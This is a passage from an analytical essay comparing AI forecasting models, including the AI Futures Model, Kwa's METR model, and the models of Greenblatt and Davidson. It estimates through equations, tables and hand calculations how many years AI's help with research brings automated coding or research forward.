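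The model's equations give a rough estimate of how much time AI's help saves between December 2025 and December 2031. In September 2025, a group of heavy users at Anthropic reported a median coding speed-up of 1.25x. The estimate assumes that AI's addition to coding labour grows at a constant percentage rate from that 0.25 to 31, the value that corresponds to an automated coder. With equal weights for labour and compute, overall progress rises from 1.03 to 1.62 times its unaided pace and averages about 1.24 times. The six years then contain about 7.4 years of unaided progress, so AI's help saves roughly 1.4 years.

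The saving depends heavily on the weight given to labour, ranging from about nine months at 30% to about 2.3 years at 70%. The calculation leaves out diminishing returns, which would lower the saving. Slower growth in compute and staff would raise it, as would AI's contribution to research taste. These estimates are rough, but it would be hard to get a saving of four or five years from these equations.

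The 2026 updates allow two comparisons that start later. In August the developers also published a simpler forecast. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the speed it added was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20x speed-up. The added speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

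With Kokotajlo's settings, the full model gave a date of about December 2027. Its median threshold is 32x instead of 20x. Using 32x in the simple forecast would move that forecast to about September 2028, nine months after the full model's date. Stronger research feedback explains part of the gap. The rest comes from the S-shaped curve, which makes coding speed-ups grow faster near the end whether or not AI helps with research. Slower growth in compute and staff pushes the full model's date later, so the effect of stronger feedback could be more than nine months.

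In November, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher that allow a closer comparison. Extrapolating recent progress in research taste, with no further acceleration from automation, gives July or September 2027. They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The median of those simulations is February 2027, five to seven months earlier. Further automation explains only part of that difference, because the simulations also start from a higher level of research taste. In the median simulation, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026.

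This comparison freezes AI's help at its late-2026 level. Removing that help entirely would have a larger effect. If the recent pace includes a 1.7x speed-up, the ten months of progress from November 2026 to September 2027 would take about 17 months without AI.

### Growth that looks like feedback

If time horizons grow exponentially instead of faster than exponentially, and nothing else changes, Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moves from 2029 to 2034. This five-year delay is more than twice the highest rough estimate of the time research feedback saves in this model. With exponential growth and a current doubling time of about four months, the date would be 2030.

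This difference comes from a parameter called the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon needs less additional effective compute than the one before. Kwa reports in a note for METR that changing this parameter alone can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

An example shows why it has so much influence. Suppose an automated coder is 12 doublings away, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and effective compute grows at a constant rate with no help from AI.

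| Reduction in each successive doubling time | Months to complete 12 doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 66 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 39 |
| 15% | 31 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 55 months, so the forecaster's guess about the required horizon hardly matters. With exponential growth, every extra doubling adds another 5.5 months. Slower growth in compute and staff lengthens the longer waits further, so a gap of a few years can grow into two decades.

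Faster-than-exponential growth and research feedback look the same on a graph of time horizons against dates, because both make the line bend upwards. Suppose the doubling time falls from six months to four. AI may have made effective compute grow 1.5 times as fast, or doubling the time horizon may now take a third less effective compute because the system has learned skills that work on tasks of any length. If people stopped using AI for research, the doubling time would return to six months in the first case and stay at four in the second. Only a graph of time horizons against effective compute could distinguish the two, and drawing it requires knowing how fast software efficiency is improving inside AI companies.

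The bend could also have a temporary cause. METR's trend has been steeper since 2024, and Kokotajlo considered in December whether this was the start of faster-than-exponential growth. He leaned against that explanation, partly because other benchmarks had also sped up, including some on which nobody expects faster-than-exponential growth. Companies had also begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They can't keep expanding it at the same rate once it uses most of their training compute, so Kokotajlo expected growth to slow towards its long-run average.

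Before the August 2026 version, the developers' own program did not fully separate the two effects. It assumed that present progress matched the human-only path, although AI was already helping. Suppose effective compute is growing tenfold a year with AI's help and would grow eightfold without it, while time horizons double every four months. The program would calculate from the eightfold growth that a doubling needs 0.30 orders of magnitude of effective compute, when it actually needs 0.33. It would then apply the lower figure to the tenfold path and forecast a doubling every 3.6 months. This would count AI's help twice and make the forecast date for the automated coder too early.

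The assumptions also affect how much time AI's help with research can save. Both of Kokotajlo's runs include this help, but the exponential run has several more years in which it can save time. The five-year difference between the runs is therefore smaller than it would be if people did all the research.

Kwa suspects that the idea of a time horizon is too vague to determine the growth factor precisely, and that estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work would give narrower forecasts. In December, Kokotajlo had similarly said that he wanted a high-quality study of coding speed every six months, and that he would have preferred to extrapolate that trend if the data existed.

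The August version follows this approach. It can use the current coding speed-up, and the rate at which AI's addition to it is doubling, to set the distance to an automated coder. This trend may also steepen near the end, but the developers expect this to matter much less than it does for the time-horizon trend. They disagree less about what coding speed an automated coder implies than about its time horizon. In December, Kokotajlo could not rule out a time horizon as short as one month or as long as a hundred years.

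One reader of the August update doubted that a speed-up could show when a company would dismiss its programmers, because however productive AI makes a programmer, the output is zero if the programmer is gone and the AI can't work alone. This objection applies most strongly to the three-number forecast, which treats a 20x speed-up as the endpoint. The full model instead calculates when AI can do every coding task, but it still infers this from speed-ups measured while people are doing part of the work.

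### How the forecasts moved during 2026

The developers adjust the model's dates before adopting them. In December, Lifland moved the median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model and later felt that the model's faults justified it.

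Their medians then moved earlier in both of the next two updates:

| Forecast for the automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | late 2029 | early 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

(The April update gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032, slightly sooner than the December post did.)

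AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. METR had revised its measurements, and new models continued the steep trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate if growth is exponential.

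These reasons all shorten the remaining distance or the time needed to cover it, and none depends on a larger research feedback. They bring the automated coder forward with or without AI's help, and probably reduce the number of years that help can save.

The developers also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario, which reaches full coding automation at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after its publication. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would take 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027. This method stretches the whole scenario by the same factor, including the acceleration from AI's help, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay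 events further.

By August the model could set the distance to an automated coder in three ways, using time horizons, coding speed-ups or revenue. The revenue method relies on a tenfold increase in a leading company's annual revenue for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is some evidence for that date, because he chose the settings before the model calculated the results. But all three use the same assumptions about compute, staff and research feedback, so an error in those assumptions would shift all three dates together.

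The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Halstead, whose first forecast appeared in August, thought the model was too confident and lowered this to 60%. One of his worries was that AI might gain technical skill faster than it becomes truthful and reliable, so that the speed-up trend slows before people can leave the coding to AI. The forecasts from August onwards assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

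The largest revision came in November, and this time research feedback was the main reason. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7x speed-up for Anthropic. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. It is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Because this is a harder milestone than the automated coder, the new forecast also implies an automated coder earlier than Lifland's August median of January 2030.

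The lower speed-ups that delayed the December model's forecast may therefore have been an overcorrection. However, the evidence comes from one company over a short period, and a speed-up that is high today isn't necessarily growing rapidly. When the developers also required their simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later than with the November figure alone, because simulations that meet this requirement typically have less growth still to come than the others. Simpler extrapolations with no further automation gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

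In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are changing their forecasts too quickly. One of his arguments is that even after AI can do all AI research, it may still lack data from other fields, and evidence from inside an AI company can't settle whether that lack will hold it back. This argument doesn't bear on the date of a superhuman AI researcher, but his other one does. He thinks growth in experiment compute is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If compute caused much of it, filtering the simulations for a 1.7x speed-up from AI selects the ones in which the feedback is too strong.

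## Kwa's eight-parameter model (February 2026): about a year when recalculated

Thomas Kwa wanted a forecast that was easier to understand than the AI Futures Model and less dependent on guesses about time horizons. He built and wrote up his version in about 15 hours. His note, published by METR (2026) in February, predicts that AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The 99% mark stands in for full automation, which AI approaches but never reaches in this model.

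Kwa did not publish a run with the feedback switched off, but his equations are simple enough to calculate one. Partial automation brings the 99% date forward by about nine months with mid-range values, and by about 13 months with values that give AI's help more influence.

### The two equations

The first equation describes progress in software:

rate of change of S = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

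S is the efficiency of algorithms, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. α sets the returns to labour, ζ the returns to compute and β the strength of diminishing returns. The equation omits AI labour because Kwa assumes that AI is always faster than people at the tasks it can do, so those tasks never delay the rest of the research.

The second equation gives the share of tasks AI can do:

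f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

C × S is the effective compute of the best AI, and E is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks. f follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly from 0%, fastest around 50% and slowly again towards 100%. The parameter v sets the curve's steepness, but Kwa gives his range for 1/v, which measures how slow automation is. At the middle of that range, raising f from 50% to 73% takes about 17 times as much effective compute. Once AI does most of the work, every tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the share left to people by slightly more than half.

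Kwa chose the logistic because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1. It also fits his intuition that, past the halfway point, each unit of progress automates a constant fraction of the remaining work. Nobody has measured the true shape of the curve.

### Parameters and conservative assumptions

| Quantity | Kwa's range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | 37.5% |
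| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Labour's share, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.235 |
| β, diminishing returns | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |
| 1/v, slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2.85 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. A colleague, David Rein, would raise the bottom of the range for 1/v to 2.1. The model also assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, and that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Compute is assumed to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slow from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058.

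Two assumptions are deliberately conservative. The first is that AI never does every task, however capable it becomes, whereas the AI Futures Model allows coding to be fully automated. The second is that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, so doing the automated tasks faster never makes up for a shortage of people on the others. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution. An earlier version of the text on METR's site lists a third conservative assumption, that time horizons do not grow faster than exponentially.

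Other choices make automation arrive sooner. The most debatable is to multiply labour and compute together, so that enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. Kwa asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model does not do this. Lifland answered that unlimited labour or unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress, which seemed implausible. Kwa found it less implausible, since an infinite workforce could do a training run by hand. He also argued that the choice has little effect, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

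A reader of the note tested this by rewriting the equation so that either input could become a bottleneck. Even in the most extreme version, where the scarcer input alone determines output, the 99% date came perhaps two years later.

### What moves the date

Kwa ran the model many times with parameters drawn at random from these ranges. The note's summary gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032, but a later passage gives mid-2032. By 2035, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold and software becomes at least a thousand times as efficient in most runs.

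In the sensitivity analysis, stronger diminishing returns and slower automation delay the date most. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034. Slow automation moves it as far as 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6, the value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. The other parameters have modest effects. Kwa expected readers to be surprised that labour's share is one of them, and explains that labour and compute both grow so fast that their relative weight matters little.

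That analysis is about when 99% automation arrives. It does not show how much of the progress towards that date depends on AI's help, which labour's share strongly affects.

### A run with AI's help frozen

The dates in the rest of this section are hand calculations from the note's equations, not output from Kwa's program. They use the middle values, which give α = 0.21 and ζ = 0.69. The note doesn't state how much compute grows during 2029, so the calculations assume it doubles that year. If it grew 2.6-fold instead, both runs would finish about four months sooner.

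The first step is to find how far effective compute has to rise. When AI can do 37.5% of tasks, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks is 0.6. At 99% it is 99, which is 165 times as high. The second equation makes this ratio proportional to effective compute raised to the power v, so effective compute has to rise by

165^2.85 ≈ 2.1 million times.

In the feedback-off run, f stays at 37.5% in the first equation, so AI keeps giving researchers the help they had in January 2026 and no more. The second equation still tracks what AI would be able to do. Measure S, L and C relative to their levels in January 2026. Fivefold annual growth is a continuous rate of ln 5, or 1.61, so

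rate of change of S = 1.61 × L^0.21 × C^0.69 × S^0.35

Multiplying both sides by 0.65 × S^(−0.35) turns the left-hand side into the rate of change of S^0.65 and removes S from the right. Adding up the changes from January 2026 then gives

S^0.65 = 1 + 1.05 × ∫ L^0.21 × C^0.69 dt

The integral depends only on the growth of staff and chips, which the note specifies. By late October 2033 it reaches about 231, so S^0.65 is about 242 and software is about 4,650 times as efficient as at the start. Compute has grown about 450-fold by then. Multiplying the software and compute gains gives 2.1 million, so 99% automation arrives then if AI's help is frozen.

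In the feedback-on run, the right-hand side has one more factor:

((1 − 0.375) / (1−f))^0.21

This is the boost from automation since January 2026. It depends on f, which depends on S, so the equation has no such shortcut and has to be solved in small steps. Effective compute reaches 2.1 million times its starting level in early February 2033. By then, software is about 7,500 times as efficient as at the start, and compute has grown about 280-fold.

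| Start of year | Tasks AI can do, feedback on | Tasks AI can do, feedback off | Boost to research from further automation | Lead over the feedback-off run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 1x | none |
| 2028 | 76.9% | 75.9% | 1.2x | 1 month |
| 2030 | 93.9% | 92.8% | 1.6x | 4 months |
| 2032 | 98.2% | 97.5% | 2.1x | 7 months |

The lead grows to just under nine months by the time AI can do 99% of tasks.

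AI's help has more influence if β is 0.3 and labour's share is at the top of its range, which makes α = 0.315 and ζ = 0.585. With these values, the same steps give 99% automation in November 2029 with the feedback on and in December 2030 with it frozen, a difference of about 13 months.

### Why automation saves so little time

Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 37.5% to 99% multiplies effective labour by 62.5, since the share left to people falls from 62.5% to 1%. But research output rises only by a factor of 62.5^0.21, or about 2.4. Most of that increase comes late. At the start of 2028, when AI can do more than three quarters of the tasks, research is only 1.2 times as productive as it would be if AI's share had stayed at 37.5%. Diminishing returns then cancel part of the gain in speed.

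Compute keeps growing whether or not AI helps. In the feedback-off run, the software is less efficient at the end, but companies have had almost nine more months to add chips. The reader who tested bottlenecks also switched off algorithmic progress, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045 from compute growth alone.

Ruling out substitution between tasks also lowers the figure. The AI Futures Model sets the substitution parameter ρ for coding tasks at about −2. With that value in the ceiling formula from Davidson's model, unlimited AI labour would raise the boost from 2.4 times to about 3.7 times.

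Changing one parameter at a time shows which of them determine the saving:

| Change from the middle values | 99% automation, feedback on | 99% automation, feedback off | Months pulled forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Feb 2033 | Oct 2033 | 9 |
| β = 0.3 | Feb 2030 | Oct 2030 | 8 |
| β = 1 | Jun 2035 | Feb 2036 | 8 |
| 1/v = 1.5 | Dec 2028 | May 2029 | 5 |
| 1/v = 4.2 | Feb 2038 | Jan 2039 | 11 |
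| Labour's share = 0.12 | Mar 2033 | Jul 2033 | 4 |
| Labour's share = 0.35 | Dec 2032 | Feb 2034 | 14 |

Stronger diminishing returns (a higher β) delay full automation by more than five years but barely change how many years partial automation saves. Extra research achieves less when β is high, but the wait is also longer, so AI has more time to help.

By contrast, raising labour's share moves the feedback-on date by only about three months, in line with Kwa's sensitivity analysis, but more than triples the saving. A higher share gives more weight to AI's contribution to labour and less to growth in chips. These effects nearly cancel while AI's contribution is growing. When that contribution is frozen, the lower weight on chip growth still delays full automation, so the saving is larger.

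So evidence on the relative importance of labour and compute affects the estimate of years saved more than the estimate of the date itself. Greenblatt's revised exponent of 0.55 provides a rough check on Kwa's α, though it applies to researchers working faster rather than to having more of them. The AI Futures Model's square-root rule for extra coders converts an exponent of 0.55 for speed to about 0.275 for the number of researchers, which is within Kwa's range and would bring the saving close to a year.

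### Removing today's help as well

Freezing AI's help at its January 2026 level still leaves researchers with a good deal of help. If AI can do 37.5% of tasks, effective labour is already 1.6 times what it would be without AI, and research output is about 1.1 times what it would be. Without that help, software efficiency would have grown by a factor of about 4.3 a year at the start, instead of 5.

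Removing all of AI's help from January 2026 onwards delays 99% automation to early December 2033, so the saving rises from nine months to ten. With β at 0.3 and the higher labour share, the saving rises from 13 months to about 15.

The difference between freezing and removing is larger if AI was already helping more than Kwa assumed in February. In a July follow-up, Kwa (2026) estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone gave its researchers a serial uplift of about 2.5x, meaning that they helped as much as if everyone worked 2.5 times as fast. The February model uses parallel uplift, which expresses the help as an equivalent increase in the number of researchers. Under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, 2.5x serial becomes 6.25x parallel, which implies that AI could already do 84% of the research tasks. The run with middle values does not reach 84%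 until mid-2028.

Restarting the calculation in July 2026 from 84%, with the other values unchanged, gives 99% automation in January 2030. Freezing AI's help at the new level delays that date by four or five months, because most of the gain has already happened. Removing AI's help altogether delays it by about nine months. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, considers a 2x uplift plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much on the basis of a single metric.

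### The AI Futures Project's reply

One of the AI Futures Model's developers welcomed a model based on uplift, but thought it gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain than the model's output implied. The developer accepted multiplying labour and compute as a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model, because people always keep some of the work. In the AI Futures Model, AI can take over coding completely, so labour can outgrow compute by much more than 100-fold.

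They disagreed more about whether uplift gives tighter forecasts than time horizons do. Kwa argued that even rough guesses about uplift rule out very late dates. If AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks would have risen at least 2.4-fold in that year. Kwa calculated that, at this pace, AI could do 95% of AI research before about 2045, even if time horizons grew no faster than exponentially. The middle values of his model imply nearly the same pace, about 2.5-fold a year in early 2026.

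The 37.5% came from an estimate on the AI Futures Project's website that AI's help was equivalent to having 1.6 times as many software engineers. The developer replied that the site was out of date and the figure should have been 1.8, which would make the share about 44% and raise the implied pace to 3.2-fold. But the developer's main objection was that there was very little evidence about present uplift or its trend, so extrapolating from two guesses could not narrow the forecast much. They agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026.

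By August, the AI Futures Project's developers had largely come to agree with Kwa's approach. They gave coding uplift the most weight of their three methods, though they still regard time horizons as easier to measure.

### What the model leaves out

Kwa does not treat research judgement as a separate skill. He regards its early stages as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and he ignores its later stages. He therefore offers the model as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how fast progress goes afterwards. In the AI Futures Model, better judgement raises research output without being limited by the small exponent on labour. If AI's judgement improves substantially before it can do 99% of the tasks, the nine-month estimate is too low.

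The model never reaches complete automation, which matters less for this date than for what happens afterwards, since the run stops at 99%. When people do 1% of the work, AI has multiplied effective labour by 100, and raising automation to 99.9% would multiply it by another ten. A company that no longer needed people at all would not have this limit.

The model also leaves out training data. One reader suggested that experiments partly substitute for it, because they generate and test new ideas, but noted that good tests usually need examples from real work. If that data is hard to get, both runs finish later. The saving could grow or shrink, depending on whether AI can help produce the data.

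Kwa wanted to test the model against the years before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible. AI did so little of the research before 2025 that data from those years contain almost none of the effect he was modeling.

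## Why the answers run from months to most of a decade

Most waits in this table start at the date of the forecast, but Davidson's seven years start when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. A "hand calculation" uses a model's published equations and settings. The AI 2027 rows cover only the simpler, time-horizon version of that model. When readers ran the more complex version with AI's help switched off, the median date moved back by a little over two years in one run and about four in another.

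| Model | End point | Meaning of "off" | With feedback | Without feedback | Years pulled forward | Share of wait saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Superhuman coder | No AI help | 3.4 years | 5 years | 1.6 | 31% | Published |
| Davidson, from 20% of tasks | All cognitive tasks | Human investment only | 5 years | 12 years | 7 | 58% | Published |
| Davidson, headline figure | All cognitive tasks | Bio Anchors, a different model | 2044 | | 6 | | Published, from a comparison of models |
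| GATE | All economically useful tasks | | 2034 | | | | No off run |
| AI 2027, as published | Superhuman coder | Help frozen at early 2025 level | 2.5 years | 6.1 years | 3.6 | 59% | Hand calculation |
| AI 2027, coding error corrected | Superhuman coder | Help frozen at early 2025 level | 3.3 years | 6.1 years | 2.8 | 46% | Hand calculation |
| AI Futures Model | Automated coder | No AI help | 6 years | 7.4 years | 1.4 | 19% | Rough inference from equations |
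| Kwa | 99% of AI research | Help frozen at January 2026 level | 7.1 years | 7.8 years | 0.7 | 9% | Hand calculation |

The number of years pulled forward is the wait without feedback multiplied by the share of it that AI saves. Davidson's estimate of seven years is about 4.5 times Greenblatt's, because the wait is 2.4 times as long and AI saves 1.9 times as large a share of it. Davidson's wait is only 1.5 times as long as Kwa's, but the share saved is about six times as large. Greenblatt's estimate is small because the superhuman coder is only five years away even without feedback, while Kwa's is small because AI hardly shortens a wait of nearly eight years.

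### Distance left

In Greenblatt's equation, AI saves 0.31 × Y years, where Y is the number of years of unaided progress left. If the speed-up rises from 1.05x to 3.6x along the same curve whatever the value of Y, AI saves about seven and a half months for Y = 2, 1.6 years for Y = 5 and over nine years for Y = 30. Two people who agree on how useful AI will be at each stage could therefore still disagree by a factor of 15 about the number of years it saves, if one thinks Y is 2 and the other thinks it is 30.

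Stretching Greenblatt's curve assumes that AI becomes useful more slowly when full automation is further away, but the extra years could instead all come at one stage. Suppose the wait would be 12 years without automation, as in Davidson's model. Stretching the curve over those 12 years saves 3.7 years. If the seven extra years all come at the start, when AI makes progress only 5% faster, the saving is 1.9 years. If they all come at the end, when progress is 3.6 times the normal pace, the saving is 6.6 years. Davidson's model is closest to the last case, because AI already does a fifth of all cognitive tasks when the 12 years begin.

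Forecasters disagree about distance even when they use the same model. In the more complex version of the AI 2027 model, Lifland and Jurkovic list seven gaps between AI that masters a set of research engineering tasks and a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median estimates for the gaps add up to 33 months of progress and Lifland's to 43. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch arrived at a combined 75 months, mainly because they expected AI to have more trouble working without outside feedback and more problems that nobody had listed. With Greenblatt's curve, those distances would give savings of 10, 13 and 23 months.

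Davidson's simulations show the same effect. In the main set, the median estimate of the training needed for full automation is about 10^36 FLOP. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy includes another set with a median of about 10^31. With this lower requirement, the median date of full automation moves from 2043 to late 2033, and the median time from 20% to 100% of tasks falls from 2.9 years to 1.7. If partial automation saves 1.5 years for each year of takeoff, the saving falls from about 4.4 years to 2.6.

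If the effective compute gap is narrow, partial automation can save only a few years. In Davidson's hand calculation, human investment alone crosses a gap of two orders of magnitude in two or three years, so AI can bring full automation forward by three years at most.

### How early the speed-up comes

Three curves over the same five years of progress show the effect of timing. All three start at 1.05x and end at 3.6x.

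| Path of the speed-up | Speed-up halfway | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rises late (Greenblatt's curve) | 1.36x | 1.6 |
| Rises in a straight line | 2.3x | 2.6 |
| Rises early (Greenblatt's curve reversed) | 3.3x | 3.2 |

The early rise saves twice as much time as the late one, and the top speed matters far less than the timing of the rise. If Greenblatt's curve stopped rising at 2x, AI would still save 1.4 years.

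This makes some disputes about very fast progress less important for the date of full automation. In August, for example, Lifland and colleagues changed the AI Futures Model so that a better algorithm doesn't improve AI's abilities until a company has trained a model with it. The change lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff but should affect the date of the automated coder much less, because the need to retrain slows progress most when new algorithms arrive quickly.

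Davidson's speed-up rises much earlier than Greenblatt's. In the toy version that matches the full model's results, AI can do 60% of tasks halfway through the stretch from 20% to 100%, and progress is then 2.5 times as fast as without AI. Greenblatt's speed-up at the halfway point is 1.36x, and the AI 2027 model's is 2.0x as coded and 1.4x as its developers intended.

### Diminishing returns

Stronger diminishing returns hardly change the number of years AI saves in Kwa's model, but adding them to one version of the AI 2027 model moved its median date by 13 months. A simple formula explains both results.

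Suppose research effort would grow steadily at a rate g without AI, and call the number of years by which AI has put the field ahead its lead. With the kind of diminishing returns Kwa uses,

pace of progress = immediate boost from AI × e^(−g × lead)

If effort would double every two years anyway, a field two years ahead of schedule faces problems it would otherwise have met with twice the effort, so it needs a boost of 2 just to keep its normal pace. This slowdown comes from the growth in human effort, which the original AI 2027 model left out of the calculation. Kwa's β, which sets how fast ideas become harder to find, does not appear in the formula because a higher β slows progress both with and without the boost.

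Applying this drag to Greenblatt's curve, with effort doubling every two years, gives much smaller savings over long distances:

| Years of unaided progress left | Saved without the drag | Saved with the drag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 months | 6.7 months |
| 5 | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 12 | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 30 | 9.4 years | 2.9 years |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculated as if all progress came from research. If some of it came from larger training runs, the time saved would be even shorter.

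In this version of the curve, AI saves at most 3.7 years, however long the wait, because that is how long effort takes to grow 3.6-fold without AI. In general, if AI multiplies research effort by some factor, it can put research ahead by no more than the time accumulated effort would have taken to grow by that factor without AI. A boost of a given size therefore saves fewer years in a field that is already growing quickly.

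Kwa's model has such an expansion. By the time AI can do 99% of tasks, it makes research 2.4 times as productive as it would be if AI's help were held fixed. But research effort from people and chips is still growing about 1.6-fold a year, so a 2.4-fold boost could not save as much as two years. It saves only nine months because most of it arrives late.

Davidson's inputs grow much more slowly. Total spending on software research grows at about 25% a year, so a tenfold boost could equal up to nine years of growth. Total spending on chip research grows even more slowly, so the same boost could equal more than twenty years. This is why Davidson still gets a saving of seven years after including diminishing returns.

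A similar argument limits the pace after full automation. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson estimates how much faster progress would go if AI did all the research but software improvements alone could not set off an explosion. The lasting speed-up depends on the research workforce's growth rate, not its size. Human staff grow slowly, while the number and quality of AI researchers grow with compute. Better software also produces better AI researchers, which multiplies the gain by 1/(1−r), where r, the strength of that loop, is below 1. Davidson's quick best guesses make software progress 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast. On those guesses, Greenblatt's 3.6x for a superhuman coder could hold only temporarily.

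### Labour against experiment compute

Partial automation mostly adds labour, so the time it saves depends on how much extra labour speeds up research when the number of chips stays the same. In Greenblatt's model, lowering the exponent on labour from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts the saving from 1.6 years to 0.8, while raising it to 0.7 increases the saving to 1.8 years.

The models differ widely on how much extra labour speeds up research. If AI does 90% of the tasks and only keeps pace with people, effective labour rises tenfold. Research then goes about 1.6 times as fast in Kwa's model and 1.7 times as fast in the AI Futures Model with equal weights for labour and compute. Greenblatt's exponent gives about 2 times, after the AI Futures Model's square-root rule converts it from faster staff to more staff. Davidson's rule for duplicated effort gives 5 times, which is somewhat too high because the full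 model reserves a share of the work for experiment compute. The gap is still large, and it is probably the main reason AI saves 58% of the wait in Davidson's model and 9% in Kwa's.

The weight given to compute may matter most when automation is fast. In Kwa's note for METR, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today in runs that reach 99% automation around 2030, and about as much as today in runs that reach it around 2035. If scarce compute can stop research outright, which Kwa's equation does not allow, it would slow the 2030 runs most. This would happen only with the feedback on, because it is AI labour that makes compute scarce.

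### Software alone, or the whole economy

The four models that forecast automated coding or automated AI research let AI speed up only software. In Davidson's model AI also designs chips and raises world output, which pays for more of them. The difference is large. In the median results of Davidson's random simulations, chips improve almost as fast as software in the last years before full automation:

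| Years before full automation | Years for FLOP per dollar to double | Years for software efficiency to double | Years for world output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Rising human investment causes some of this acceleration. Davidson also thinks output grows too fast in the model, because companies in it can use new AI systems without delay.

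The toy version of Davidson's model gives a rough estimate of how much time AI saves by speeding up chips and spending as well as software. In the hand calculation without AI, software accounts for about a third of the growth in effective compute once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. If AI sped up only that third, it would save about 4.7 of the 12 years instead of 7.2, so chips and spending account for around two and a half years of the saving. Davidson did not publish a run with software feedback alone, so nobody can check this estimate against one.

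A model's scope matters less when it forecasts a short wait. Forethought estimates that AI's improvements to software take days to months to produce better AI, while improvements to chip designs take months and new chip factories take years. AI-funded factories would barely have opened in a forecast that reaches a superhuman coder in three or four years, but they could matter a great deal over 12 years.

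The AI Futures Project makes a similar judgement about the wait between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at almost everything. Its model leaves out automated chip research, and Brendan Halstead, one of its developers, thinks that including it would make a wait of more than five years quite unlikely. He therefore limits the wait in each simulation, choosing with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit.

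### Inputs that slow down

A slowdown in compute and staff adds most to the saving when it falls between the two finishing dates, because it then delays only the feedback-off run. Greenblatt's model has no slowdown, but if the underlying pace halved on the day the superhuman coder arrived, the saving would rise from 1.6 years to 3.1, even though AI would have contributed no more.

Slower inputs explain most of the difference between Greenblatt's result and the AI 2027 model's. The two models compare well because both can start with five years of progress left and both end at a superhuman coder. If AI's help stays at its starting level, it saves 1.3 years in Greenblatt's model and 3.6 years in the AI 2027 model.

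| Change to the AI 2027 model | Years saved |
|---|---|
| As published | 3.6 |
| Compute and staff keep growing at their 2024 rates | 2.1 |
| The coding error is also corrected | 1.5 |
| The final speed-up is also Greenblatt's | 1.3 |

The slowdown of 2028 and 2029 accounts for about a year and a half of the difference, the coding error for a little over half a year, and the higher final speed-up for about two months. These amounts would shift slightly if the changes were made in another order. For example, the slowdown accounts for 1.3 years if the error is corrected first.

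Compute growth also slows after 2029 in Kwa's model, but this has little effect on the time saved. Both runs are still going when growth slows, and the run with feedback off lasts only nine months longer.

### The end point

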